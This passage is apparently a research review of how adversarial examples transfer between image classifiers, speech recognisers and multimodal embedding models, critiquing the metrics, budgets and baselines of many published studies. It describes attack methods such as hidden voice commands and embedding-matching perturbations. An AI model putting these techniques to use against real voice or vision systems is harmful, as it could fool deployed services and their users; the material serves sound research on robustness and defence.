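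Recent attacks also transfer unevenly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* allows targeted attacks 300 steps and untargeted ones ten. L2T was the strongest targeted attack in its comparison of methods that transform the image during the search. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, L2T produced the chosen label 93.6% of the time on a network called Visformer, 41.5% on a standard vision transformer, and 0.2% on an adversarially trained network.

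### How much the settings matter

Wang and colleagues varied the goal and the budget but kept the same surrogate, an ordinary ResNet-50. They used only images that all the models classified correctly. The table shows average transfer to three newer classifiers, for a standard gradient attack and for OPS, the strongest of the seven attacks they compared.

| Goal and budget | Standard attack | OPS |
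|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label, 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Chosen label, 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Chosen label, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

So the same attack can have a transfer rate of 72% or almost zero. The targeted figures may be somewhat low, because the paper lists only ten steps for attacks on classifiers, and Zhao and colleagues had criticised such short searches.

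The surrogate can matter as much as the attack. When Wang and colleagues made untargeted examples on an adversarially trained Swin-B network instead of ResNet-50, the standard attack's success rate at 16/255 rose to 78.5%, though on a slightly different set of ordinary classifiers. They warn that high rates at this budget may come from damage to the image's content rather than a weakness the models share. That concern is reasonable, but perturbation size cannot be the whole explanation, because the standard attack on ResNet-50 had the same budget and rarely fooled the other models.

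They therefore prefer untargeted tests at 4/255, with targeted tests at 16/255 as a further check. Anyone comparing image transfer with speech transfer needs to say which row of the table the image figure matches. A speech attack that must produce an exact sentence is closer to the third row than the first.

### New collections of pictures

In several papers that report "cross-domain" transfer, the new domain is a different collection of images, often with different labels. The attacked model is still an image classifier, so success doesn't show whether the attack would work on audio.

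The best-known result is from Naseer, Khan and colleagues' *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019). They trained a generator on paintings, comics or chest X-rays, then used it to alter ImageNet photographs, changing each colour value by at most 10 steps. The abstract gives success rates of up to about 99%.

In this experiment, the pictures used to train the generator can differ from the victim's training data, and the surrogate classifier that guides the training can differ from the victim. The paper's results for one victim, the ImageNet classifier VGG-19, let us separate the effects of these two differences. An attack counts as successful if it changes the label the victim assigns.

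| Training pictures | Surrogate classifier | Success on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Comics | VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | 99.6% |
| Comics | ResNet-152, trained on ImageNet | 88.8% |
| Comics | Chest X-ray classifier | 48.5% |
| Chest X-rays | Chest X-ray classifier | 40.8% |
| None (random noise) | None | 23.6% |

The attack reached the 99% rate only with a surrogate trained on the victim's dataset and built almost the same way as the victim. Replacing photographs with comics lowered the success rate very little, but replacing the surrogate with an X-ray classifier lowered it a great deal. When both the pictures and the surrogate came from the X-ray collection, the attack's success rate was 17 percentage points higher than random noise's on VGG-19 and only about four points higher on two other victims. At a budget of 32 steps, the attack fooled VGG-19 88% of the time, compared with 61% for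 noise.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, tested the opposite direction, with an attacker who knew only ImageNet and had to fool classifiers for seven other image collections. They trained the generator to disrupt features in the middle of the surrogate network, because features near the output are more specific to ImageNet's labels. They also tried randomly varying the brightness and contrast statistics of the training pictures and concentrating the attack on areas to which many of the surrogate's features responded.

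With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10 steps, the version with varied statistics had these effects on small or general pictures:

| Collection | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 93.8% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100, everyday objects | 74.3% | 20.8% |
| STL-10, everyday objects | 77.6% | 67.6% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 96.0% | 88.0% |

On nine classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft, the other version of the attack cut average accuracy from 90.9% to 40.7%. The attack clearly carried over to some unfamiliar datasets, but the kind of picture may not be the only reason its effect differed between them. The bird, car and aircraft images were 448 pixels wide, while the house-number images were 32 pixels wide, and the classifiers had different designs.

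### Chosen labels on unfamiliar datasets

Targeted attacks have a further problem when the surrogate model lacks the victim model's labels. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) used related labels as stand-ins in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?* and found that targeted transfer was possible. The attacker still needs to know of a suitable stand-in.

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, argue that most earlier claims of targeted transfer across datasets relied on leaked information. The attacker supposedly knew nothing about the victim's dataset, but trained the generator using a surrogate classifier that had been trained on that dataset. They include both papers by Naseer and colleagues in this criticism. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) likewise criticises a popular way of testing transfer for assuming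 knowledge that a black-box attacker would not have.

Gonçalves and colleagues gave their generator a picture of the target and trained it to reproduce that picture's features. They used 200 ImageNet labels for training, then tested the attack on other datasets with a perturbation limit of 16/255. One of the methods they compared it with was CGNC, which describes the target in words.

The right baseline for such a test is 1/K, where K is the number of labels. If the attacker tries every label as the target and the victim's answer never depends on the choice, one attempt in K succeeds by coincidence. CGNC scored about 0.5% on 200 kinds of bird and 9.9% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which is almost exactly 1/K in both cases, so it had no useful control over the label.

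The new method reached 5–21% on birds, cars and aircraft, well above chance. House numbers and STL-10 each have ten classes, so chance is 10%. The method reached 16–19% on house numbers and 6–7% on STL-10. A score below chance can happen if most altered pictures keep their original label and the attacker never chooses that label as the target.

A further experiment tested whether the earlier methods had overfitted to their training labels. The researchers targeted only the 800 ImageNet labels left out of training and measured how many misclassified pictures received one of the 200 training labels instead. The share was 16–19% with random noise and similar with the new method, but 26–40% with CGNC and another earlier method. Those generators were partly pushing pictures towards their training labels rather than the requested target. An evaluation that uses the same targets for training and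 testing would not detect this.

### Chest X-rays need a different threat model

The attacker's goal can also differ between kinds of images. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2023), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues explain why the usual test for photographs is a poor fit for medical images. One X-ray can show several diseases, radiologists often disagree about the correct labels, and some mistakes are much more harmful than others. For example, confusing two diseases that have the same treatment may matter little. An attacker is also unlikely to have access to a particular hospital's model and data.

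A review of 16 earlier studies of attacks on X-ray classifiers found that all used a single X-ray dataset, and nine tested only one network design. Most reduced the task to two or three possible answers.

For their own tests, they replaced ordinary accuracy with the overlap between the k most likely labels and the model's top k predictions. If two of the top three match, the score is 2/3. They then attacked six networks with the same design, each trained on different X-rays. When only the top label counted, the network trained on the NIH collection scored roughly ten times as high under attack as the one trained on CheXpert. When the top three counted, a network trained on a mixture of collections scored highest. Scores also depended on the test images. The NIH network scored 13.8% on NIH images, 34.4% on CheXpert images and 3.3% on images from a third collection, PadChest.

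These rankings are less reliable than the argument behind them. Ghamizi and colleagues chose test images at random rather than using only those the networks labelled correctly, and their tables don't give scores for unaltered images. Some networks scored higher under direct attack than on examples made with another network, the opposite of what one would expect. Errors that the networks would make even on unaltered images may therefore account for part of the differences.

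They also designed an attack around medical risk, which pushes the classifier towards diseases that rarely occur together with the one it scores as most likely, assuming that such mistakes are more dangerous. The NIH network's top-label score fell from 13.8% under the usual attack to about 3% under this one. None of the standard error measures tracked this risk closely, so a hospital that chose its classifier by an ordinary robustness score could end up with one that makes more dangerous mistakes.

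## Measuring transfer between speech models

Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech produce any transcript they chose, but they left open whether the same recordings would fool a second recogniser. Later researchers at first found almost no targeted transfer, but then found a good deal of it between certain newer models.

### Identically trained recognisers

In their 2020 survey of attacks on voice systems, Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer under conditions that favoured the attacker. They trained a set of DeepSpeech recognisers on the same recordings with the same settings, changing only the random seed that fixes a network's starting parameters. They then trained more recognisers that also shared a seed. Each recogniser took about two days to train and got about 8% of words wrong.

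The researchers picked 98 recordings that all the recognisers transcribed correctly. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, they made 17,243 adversarial examples, each aimed at one of 11 phrases, such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". None of the examples produced its phrase on another recogniser, even one trained with the same seed, and the phrase did not appear among that recogniser's ten most likely transcripts.

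The researchers also tried projected gradient descent, keeping only examples to which the surrogate gave a confidence above 0.9. This produced 239,968 examples, and again none transferred. They attribute this to the graphics cards used for training, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run, so two recognisers trained with the same seed still end up with different decision boundaries.

The huge example counts make the result look more certain than it is, because many examples came from the same recording and phrase. The first experiment had at most 98 × 11 = 1,078 combinations of recording and phrase. If those were independent trials, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. A rate that low would make the attack useless in practice, but the result applies to only one recogniser design.

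Some targets did transfer. For each recording, the researchers also aimed at the transcript that the recogniser ranked second, after the correct one. For "Mary had a little lamb", that might be "Mary belittled a lamb". Quiet examples then transferred 6.5% of the time and louder ones 40%. With the third-ranked transcript, the rates fell to 3.0% and 31%. An attacker has little use for such targets, but the recognisers evidently share some weaknesses. Anyone reporting a transfer rate for speech therefore needs to say how far the target was from the original words.

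### Was the attack overfitted?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, rejected the survey's conclusion that transfer almost always fails. They suspected that the survey's examples were too closely fitted to one model. They started from the same gradient-based attack on an early version of DeepSpeech, but used a noise model to make the changes more robust and confined them to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 Hz.

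The experiment used ten everyday commands, each hidden in a two-second clip of a song. Five of these transferred to other recognisers. The table gives the number of examples that fooled each system. Results on a third version of DeepSpeech were almost the same as on the second.

| Command | Surrogate (DeepSpeech 0.1.0) | DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Microsoft's programming interface | Microsoft's website |
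|---|---|---|---|---|
| where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 | 90 |
| how is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 | 71 |
| open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 | 69 |

These results show that gradient-based examples can transfer to a commercial recogniser, but give little indication of how often they do. Chen and colleagues used one song clip per command and saved the audio every ten steps, so all 141 successes in the first row come from a single search. They also counted a success if the command appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts, or in the top five from Microsoft's programming interface. This looser scoring can't explain why their results differ from the survey's, because the survey also checked the top ten and found no successes.

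Loudness is a more likely reason. The signal-to-noise ratios ran from about 4 to 12 dB, so the added noise had between 6% and 41% as much power as the song. The table also shows that examples for "turn off the light" almost always fooled Microsoft's interface but never the next version of DeepSpeech, the model they were made on. If transfer depended mainly on how alike two models are, the newer DeepSpeech should have been easier to fool than Microsoft's interface.

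Perhaps the search had partly recreated the sound of the command, which a better recogniser could pick out of the music. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation, attributing poor transfer to weak features of the target phrase. In their shorter clips, the letters of "weather" were spread over time much as they are in synthetic speech, but the match was worse in four-second clips. If the phrase is faintly present in the audio, some of this transfer comes from recognisers correctly transcribing hidden speech, and a listening test would be needed to show how much of it people hear.

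So the survey's finding of zero transfer holds for the standard attack on DeepSpeech but not for gradient-based attacks in general. Later experiments only partly support Chen and colleagues' explanation that overfitting caused the lack of transfer.

### Taking a small recogniser apart

Abdullah and colleagues ran their 2022 ablation on a tiny digit recogniser because full-sized speech recognisers showed no transfer. They trained several copies of wav2letter, a large recogniser without a recurrent network, and no adversarial examples transferred even between those copies.

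The digit recogniser had only about 250,000 parameters, and its five copies were 95% accurate on average. The test used only recordings that all five transcribed correctly. The researchers tried to turn each digit into every other digit. They ran each search for 500 steps and saved an example every 50 steps if the surrogate was more than 99% confident in it. This gave 4,050 examples, possibly from as few as 405 searches. They set no limit on the size of the change, so all the rates below favour the attacker.

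The structure of the output affected transfer more than the use of sound as input did. Altering the output caused the two largest changes from the 42% baseline, raising transfer to 99% with a single label per recording and lowering it to 4% with sequences of four numbers. The 99% result is the most informative because that recogniser still took sound as its input, used MFCC and had a recurrent network, so none of the three is enough to prevent targeted transfer.

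The image test supports this only weakly. The 19% for handwritten digits came from pictures flattened to fit the audio system, which left neighbouring pixels far apart. In a separate test, the researchers gave digit pictures to an ordinary convolutional network of about the same size, and every targeted example transferred, even when the changes were limited. The transfer rate for images was therefore 19% or 100%, depending on the network.

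The 100% figure for images comes from small pictures with ten possible labels, so it is not a fair standard either. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, Liu and colleagues' early targeted examples transferred between 0% and 4% of the time when they used a single surrogate. Targeted transfer to a speech recogniser that has to output four words looks no worse than that.

Changing one part at a time also can't show how the effects of the parts combine. Removing the recurrent network (which raised transfer to 88%) and simplifying the output each increased transfer so much that their effects must overlap. Some of the drop to 19% with 30 words may have occurred because the copies agreed less often on ordinary recordings (87%, down from 92%), although Abdullah and colleagues doubt that this five-point difference could account for most of it.

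Without MFCC, transfer fell from 65% after 50 steps to 57% after 500, as the examples fit the surrogate more closely. With MFCC, it hardly changed. Overfitting did reduce transfer in this small system, but its effect was much smaller than that of the output.

### The cost of requiring every word

The drop from 42% to 4% looks like a dramatic loss of transfer, but simple arithmetic predicts most of it. Abdullah and colleagues do not make this calculation. Suppose each word in a sequence transfers independently with probability 0.42. The chance that all four transfer is then

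0.42⁴ ≈ 0.031

or about 3%, close to the measured 4%. A typical English sentence has around 15 words, and 0.42¹⁵ is about two in a million. The same formula shows how demanding an exact match is at other word-level rates:

| Chance that each word transfers | Four words all correct | Fifteen words all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 3% | 0.0002% |
| 81% | 43% | 4% |
| 95% | 81% | 46% |

Much of the apparent difference in transfer between single-word and sentence recognisers may come from the scoring rule. An experimenter who counts only perfect transcripts could report zero transfer even if the attack reliably changed two in every five words to ones the attacker chose.

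The assumption that words fail independently is rough. On ordinary recordings, the copies agreed with each other 92% of the time on single numbers and 86% of the time on four-number sequences. If agreement means matching whole transcripts, independent failures would have put the second figure at about 72% (0.92⁴). The close match between 3% and 4% may therefore be partly luck.

Exact matching can't explain the survey's results on DeepSpeech either. Three of the survey's target phrases ("open the door", "take a picture" and "delete my messages") have only three words. If each word transferred 42% of the time, about 7% of those examples should have transferred, but none of the 5,875 did. Each word must also be much harder to transfer in a full-sized recogniser with a large vocabulary.

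Olivier and colleagues tested more directly how a demanding target affects transfer. They trained five copies of a small modern recogniser on 100 hours of audiobooks. Their attack aimed only to add the word "But" to the start of an otherwise correct transcript. It worked on the surrogate at least 96% of the time and transferred to the other copies 18% of the time on average, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. If each word transferred independently at that rate, a chosen five-word sentence would transfer about twice in 10,000 attempts.

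They also made an image attack on CIFAR-10 more demanding by specifying the order of the top k labels rather than only the top label. As k increased, success stayed above 95% on the surrogate, but on another network it fell from above 30% at k = 1 towards 10%, the level of random guessing. Targeted image attacks can therefore fail to transfer, as speech attacks do, if the target is demanding enough.

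Speaker recognition offers a comparison from real audio systems. A speaker recogniser processes sound much as a speech recogniser does, but it outputs a probability for each known speaker instead of a transcript. Abdullah and colleagues cite *Who Is Real Bob?* (2019) as evidence that targeted examples do transfer between speaker recognisers that work regardless of what the person says. This fits their explanation, although speaker and speech recognisers also differ in their training and in how many answers they can give.

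They suggest that a voice login could resist such attacks by checking the spoken words as well as the speaker, because the attacker would then have to fool a speech recogniser too. This defence depends on speech recognisers continuing to resist transferred examples.

### Recognisers with shared pretraining

Many newer speech recognisers, such as Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, learn in two stages. In the first, called self-supervised pretraining, the model trains on a large amount of untranscribed speech, learning to predict hidden parts of each recording from the rest. In the second, engineers fine-tune it on a smaller set of transcribed recordings.

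Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, found the first signs that attacks transfer better between pretrained speech recognisers than between those trained only on transcribed speech. They ran a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack and measured the word error rate against the attacker's chosen sentence, so a lower rate means a more successful attack. The rate was 86% or higher when attacks were transferred between recognisers trained only on transcribed speech. It was 48% in one direction and 61% in the other between two Wav2Vec2 recognisers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

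Shared parameters can't be the whole explanation. The 86% came from two ordinary recognisers with the same encoder, and a targeted attack still barely carried over between them. Examples made on a large Wav2Vec2 model reached 63% on a smaller one with separate parameters. The rate was 91% in the opposite direction, so transfer in one direction doesn't imply transfer in the other.

Olivier and colleagues had much more success with a stronger attack. They altered 85 short recordings and gave each a target sentence of similar length taken from elsewhere. They attacked a Wav2Vec2 and a HuBERT recogniser together to avoid fitting the noise to one model, ran 10,000 steps, and kept the version that worked best on a third model. The added noise had about a thousandth of the speech's power. The table leaves out the three models used to make the examples and two other Wav2Vec2 models, on which the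 targeted scores were 51% and 54%.

| Victim | Self-supervised pretraining | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Audiobooks | 81% | 100% |
| Data2Vec Large | Audiobooks | 66% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2 Base | Audiobooks | 56% | 100% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | Audiobooks | 50% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | Audiobooks and other speech | 22% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | Common Voice | 20% | 100% |
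| M-CTC Large | None | 8% | 76% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7% | 63% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6% | 91% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | None | 6% | 86% |

Targeted success here is one minus the word error rate against the target, with a minimum of zero, so a sentence that only partly matches the target can still add to the score. If errors were independent, a score of 81% on ten-word targets would mean a perfect transcript about 12% of the time. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share of perfect transcripts is probably higher, but the 81% still isn't comparable to the survey's 0%, which counted exact matches.

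The choice of unit can greatly change the result. In one test on a Wav2Vec2 recogniser, the same examples scored 43% when measured by characters and 0% when measured by words.

Part of the 81% also came from a language model that corrects the recogniser's output towards plausible English. Without it, the score was 64%. The attacker's targets were ordinary English sentences, so these corrections helped the output match them.

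The scores of 6–8% in the last four rows probably do not show that the attack controlled the transcripts. With louder noise, targeted success rose on most of the pretrained victims but fell to 1–4% on these four. These models may have kept transcribing parts of the original sentence, which shared a few common words with the target, until the louder noise obscured those words too.

### Is pretraining the cause?

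The victim models in that experiment differed in many ways besides pretraining, so Olivier and colleagues trained two Wav2Vec2 recognisers from scratch. These were less accurate than the pretrained ones, which could also have affected transfer. To check this, they included a pretrained model fine-tuned on only ten hours of speech. It got 11.1% of words wrong, compared with 11.3% for the smaller model trained from scratch.

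The difference remained. Examples made on two large pretrained recognisers had a character-level success rate of about 43% on the pretrained victim and 7–11% on the other victim. Two random English sentences match by about 15–20% on this scale, so of these only the 43% result shows any transfer. Between the two models trained from scratch, the success rates were 19% and 23% by characters and zero by words.

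Common training data is not enough to explain this, because three of the four resistant recognisers in the table had learned from the same transcribed audiobooks as the surrogates. Olivier and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes models learn more of the same features. There are many ways to transcribe speech, so two recognisers trained only for that task may rely on different cues. A model that has to predict missing audio needs to learn nearly everything in the signal, so two such models should share more features. The researchers did not measure this overlap and call the explanation a hypothesis.

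The experiments also provide evidence about overfitting. Olivier and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the surrogate while searching for the noise, a technique called dropout that engineers normally use in training. Without it, the attack on the surrogate converged faster and the examples stopped transferring. Chen and colleagues were therefore right that an overfitted example transfers badly. But dropout did not help against recognisers trained from scratch, so at 30 dB a better search was not enough to make the examples transfer to them.

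The 2022 paper calls self-supervised learning "the main cause" of the vulnerability. A 2023 version, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, calls it "a major cause". The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because the surrogate's size, accuracy and amount of pretraining audio also made a difference.

### Attacks that accept any wrong transcript

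Untargeted attacks transfer much more easily than targeted ones. In the table above, they ruined most of the transcript even on recognisers where the targeted attack had no effect. Olivier and Raj saw the same pattern with weaker attacks. At 25 dB, untargeted examples raised the error rate of one ordinary recogniser from 5% to 14% and of another from 4% to 34%. Between Wav2Vec2 models of different sizes, the rates reached 37% and 46%.

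Models that share a pretrained base are especially vulnerable to transferred attacks. In another experiment, Olivier and Raj attacked only the public Wav2Vec2 base model, which had not yet been trained to transcribe. They altered recordings to push the model's internal representation as far as possible from that of the original. At 20 dB, the same altered recordings produced word error rates of 82% and 96% on two recognisers fine-tuned from that base, but only 10% on a larger Wav2Vec2 model and between 8% and 23% on four unrelated recognisers.

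Nafez and colleagues found an equally severe effect with Whisper. Their defence, TransferBreaker, is meant to prevent this transfer from a public model to private models derived from it.

Abdullah and colleagues had already suspected such a link in their 2020 survey. An earlier attack, CommanderSong, hid commands in music, and its examples transferred from the Kaldi toolkit to the commercial recogniser iFlytek but not to DeepSpeech. Abdullah's group guessed that iFlytek was running a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model. If so, a successful attack on a commercial product may reveal more about the product's origins than about speech recognisers in general.

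The survey also describes *signal processing attacks*, which need no surrogate. They exploit differences between human hearing and the fixed calculations at the front of a recogniser. One of them, Kenansville, deletes the weakest frequency components of a recording. The survey counts these attacks as transferable, though at the time none could produce a chosen transcript from clean-sounding audio. When Olivier and Raj tried Kenansville on clear audiobook recordings, it had little effect unless the distortion was easy to hear. They suspect it works best on recordings that are already hard to transcribe.

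### Crossing from one architecture to another

*Hearing the Unspoken* (June 2026) tests untargeted transfer between families of recognisers. Its attack works on live speech. It uses the first few seconds and a language model to predict what the speaker will say next, then adds noise to a three-second stretch of what follows, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB.

Noise trained on Wav2Vec2 raised that model's error rate from about 2% to between 21% and 36%, depending on the length of audio the attack had received. The same noise gave HuBERT an error rate of 9–19%. Noise trained on HuBERT transferred less well, giving Wav2Vec2 an error rate of 4–12%. These rates are for whole recordings, and the attack left most of each recording unaltered, so they understate the damage to the altered part.

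The noise had almost no effect on Whisper, with four versions of the attack all leaving the error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. *Hearing the Unspoken* concludes that perturbations transfer within a family of recognisers but not between families. However, Whisper differs from the other two models in several ways, and the experiment can't show which difference blocked the attack. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT take the raw waveform as input and output characters frame by frame, while Whisper takes a spectrogram (a picture of how much energy each frequency has over time) and outputs one token after another. Whisper was also trained on far more transcribed speech.

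*Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain* (2025) isolates one of these differences more closely. Tian, Long and colleagues attacked networks that label one-second clips of city noise, such as car horns. Some networks took the waveform as input and others took a spectrogram. The attack was untargeted and each clip had a single label, so the results did not depend on transcripts.

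Examples made on a waveform network succeeded 96.0% of the time on waveform input and 19.0% on spectrogram input. Examples made on a spectrogram network succeeded 88.6% of the time on spectrogram input and 23.7% on waveform input. The higher figure in each pair appears to be the success rate on the surrogate itself, so the lower figures are the better measure of transfer. They show that a different front end can block most examples even when the output is as simple as possible. This may be partly why noise made on Wav2Vec2 failed on Whisper.

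Tian and colleagues closed some of the gap by attacking one network of each kind together and continually adjusting the balance between them. Their headline rates, 96.6% and 89.8%, are again for the two surrogates. Across the other ten networks, the averages work out at about 37% for waveform input and 39% for spectrogram input. One of the ten, a recurrent network, misclassified 37% of the examples, about the same as two of the convolutional networks. Its recurrent design did not provide much protection here, although an untargeted attack on a single label is the easiest case.

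In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did transfer untargeted examples between Whisper and the other two models, though in the opposite direction. They made the examples on a small version of Whisper. The word error rate was 75.4% on this surrogate, 53.0% on the largest Whisper model, 42.1% on Wav2Vec2 and 39.8% on HuBERT.

Liao and colleagues' attack passes the speech through WavLM, another self-supervised model, and slightly changes the resulting features. A vocoder, a network that turns features back into sound, then generates a new waveform. An ordinary waveform attack, which adds noise directly to the recording, raised the surrogate's error rate slightly more, to 77.7%, but the researchers report that most such attacks transferred poorly to HuBERT and Wav2Vec2.

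The result doesn't contradict *Hearing the Unspoken*, because the transfer direction, the attack and the budget all differ. Liao and colleagues limit the change to 10% of the size of the WavLM features, which doesn't directly limit how much the waveform changes. WavLM also shaped the examples, along with Whisper. It belongs to the same broad family as the HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 victim models, so changing its features may have been particularly likely to disturb theirs.

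Regenerating speech can also introduce errors without any attack. To separate these errors from those the attack causes, an evaluator should pass the original recordings through WavLM and the vocoder, then subtract the resulting error rate from the error rate under attack.

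## Comparing image, audio and text inputs to the same model

An image classifier and a speech recogniser differ in their input, network, output and scoring rule at once. Models that accept several modalities allow a cleaner test. An experimenter can keep the model, the task and the list of possible answers the same, alter a photograph in one run and a recording in the next, and compare how often the attacks succeed.

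Many of these models have a separate *encoder* for each modality. An encoder turns its input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the content, and everything after the encoder works only with embeddings. In the model ImageBind, a photograph of a dog, a recording of barking and the word "dog" have similar embeddings.

The encoders still differ in design and training data, and a model may recognise photographs far better than sounds even without an attack. The attack budgets also use different units. A gap between two modalities on one model may therefore come from an encoder or a budget rather than the physical form of the input. But comparing inputs to the same model does hold the output fixed, and the output mattered most when Abdullah and colleagues analysed the components of a small speech recogniser.

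### Matching a picture or a sound to a chosen text

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, altered pictures and sounds so that their embeddings moved close to the embedding of a text the attacker had chosen. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If E is the encoder for the altered input and E_text the encoder for text, the attack minimises

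1 − cos( E(x + δ), E_text(t) )

with a cap on the largest value in δ. Nothing in this formula refers to pixels, labels or transcripts, so the attacker can switch from pictures to sounds by switching encoders. Method portability rarely gets simpler than this.

The researchers attacked ImageBind and a similar model, AudioCLIP, with full access to both. They took 100 inputs from each collection and gave most of them random target texts. The system classifies an input by picking the label whose embedding is nearest.

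| Altered input | Model | Correct label before the attack | Attacker's label, small budget | Attacker's label, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | ImageBind | 67% | 93% at 1/255 | 100% at 4/255 |
| Photograph | AudioCLIP | 27% | 90% at 1/255 | 100% at 4/255 |
| Sound | ImageBind | 23% | 13% at 0.005 | 100% at 0.05 |
| Sound | AudioCLIP | not given | 93% at 0.005 | 99% at 0.05 |
| Thermal image | ImageBind | 68% | 39% at 1/255 | 100% at 8/255 |

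With a large enough budget, the attack nearly always works on every modality, so only small budgets can show differences between them. However, the image and audio budgets measure different things, even when the numbers are similar. On ImageBind, the attack had a 93% success rate on photographs and 13% on sounds, with nearly the same number as the budget (1/255 is about 0.004). ImageBind receives sound as a spectrogram, and the attack changed the decibel values in that spectrogram. AudioCLIP receives the waveform, and a budget of 0.005 was enough for a 93% success rate. The budgets therefore can't be used to compare the two audio rows with each other or with the photographs.

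The accuracy before the attack is more informative. ImageBind labelled only 23% of unaltered sounds correctly, but at the larger budget it gave every altered sound the attacker's label. Cosine similarity averaged 0.11 between a sound and its true label, but reached 0.78 between an altered sound and its false label. A model that recognises sounds badly can therefore still be easy to steer with them. ImageBind's training data contained no pairs of sound and text, so the model had learned to connect the two only through images.

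Attacks on thermal images and photographs can be compared in the same units. The thermal images had only two possible labels, "person" and "street", and ImageBind mislabelled 32% of them without any attack. The attack raised that to only 39% at 1/255 and to 87% at 4/255, while on photographs it always worked at 4/255. Zhang, Jha and colleagues suggest that this is because thermal images match their labels weakly even before the attack, and because they have one colour channel instead of three, so the attacker has fewer values to change. Whatever the reason, two kinds of image can differ in how hard they are to attack on the same model, so a difference between images and sounds need not be due to anything specific to sound.

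### When the attacker doesn't know the exact words

These attacks targeted the exact text used in the test. Someone searching for pictures of elephants might type "a walking elephant" when the attacker had prepared for "a photo of an elephant". *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on wordings the attacker had not used. It compared the earlier method, which targets one description, with its own Proxy Targeted Attack (PTA), which targets many descriptions of the same thing at once.

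An attacker does better by targeting the average direction of many possible descriptions than by targeting one. Suppose every embedding has length 1, and let V be the total variance among the embeddings of possible descriptions. If an altered input exactly matches one randomly chosen description, its average similarity to another is 1 − V. If it points in the average direction of all of them, its average similarity to a description is √(1 − V). With V = 0.36, these are 0.64 and 0.80. The more the descriptions vary, the greater the proportion of similarity an attacker loses by targeting only one.

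The next table compares their results for different modalities on the same dataset. In classification, success means the model outputs the attacker's label. In retrieval, it means the altered input and the attacker's target are the top match. The image rows are averages over three models.

| Altered input | Collection | Task | One description | PTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | XmediaNet | Classification | 99% | 99% |
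| Audio | XmediaNet | Classification | 100% | 100% |
| Image | XmediaNet | Retrieval | 73% | 92% |
| Audio | XmediaNet | Retrieval | 0.3% | 65% |
| Image | MSCOCO | Retrieval | 20% | 63% |
| Text | MSCOCO | Retrieval | 11% | 24% |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that audio attacks are about as effective as image attacks, which is right for classification but not for retrieval. In retrieval, audio attacks did worse than image attacks with either method, and with a single description they failed almost completely. A researcher who had ported only the older attack and tested it only on retrieval would have reported that audio inputs were nearly immune to attack.

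The wording probably explains much of that failure. In the earlier study's attack on ImageBind, which used the exact caption and the same nominal audio budget of 0.01, the altered sound retrieved that caption 48% of the time. The comparison is rough because the collections differ.

Text was harder to attack than images. The paper attributes this to words being discrete, which is plausible and agrees with what HotFlip found for whole words, but the experiment changed the attack as well as the input. It used projected gradient descent on images and sounds, with caps of 8/255 and 0.01 respectively, and a word-replacement method on text that could change at most 10% of the tokens, or one token in a ten-token caption. A one-word limit can't be compared directly with a cap of 8/255, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from text itself and how much from a strict budget.

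### Attacks through sound alone

The sound-only attack in *SoundBreak* learns a single ten-second noise and adds it to every clip, repeating it for longer clips. On VideoLLaMA2, a model that answers questions about videos, the strongest version cut accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions from 95.6% to 3.9%. That is worse than random guessing, so the noise pushed the model away from the right answer as well as drowning out useful sound, even though the video still showed what was happening.

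However, the noise was very loud. The strongest attack had a signal-to-noise ratio of −6.23 dB, so the noise had about four times the power of the original sound. An attack aimed only at the audio encoder succeeded 89% of the time, with noise about one and a half times as powerful as the sound. The versions with a ratio above zero succeeded between 15% and 56% of the time, though their noise was still nearly as powerful as the sound. These figures are not comparable to an image success rate at 8/255. The study also doesn't show that sound is the weakest input to these models, because it never attacked the video.

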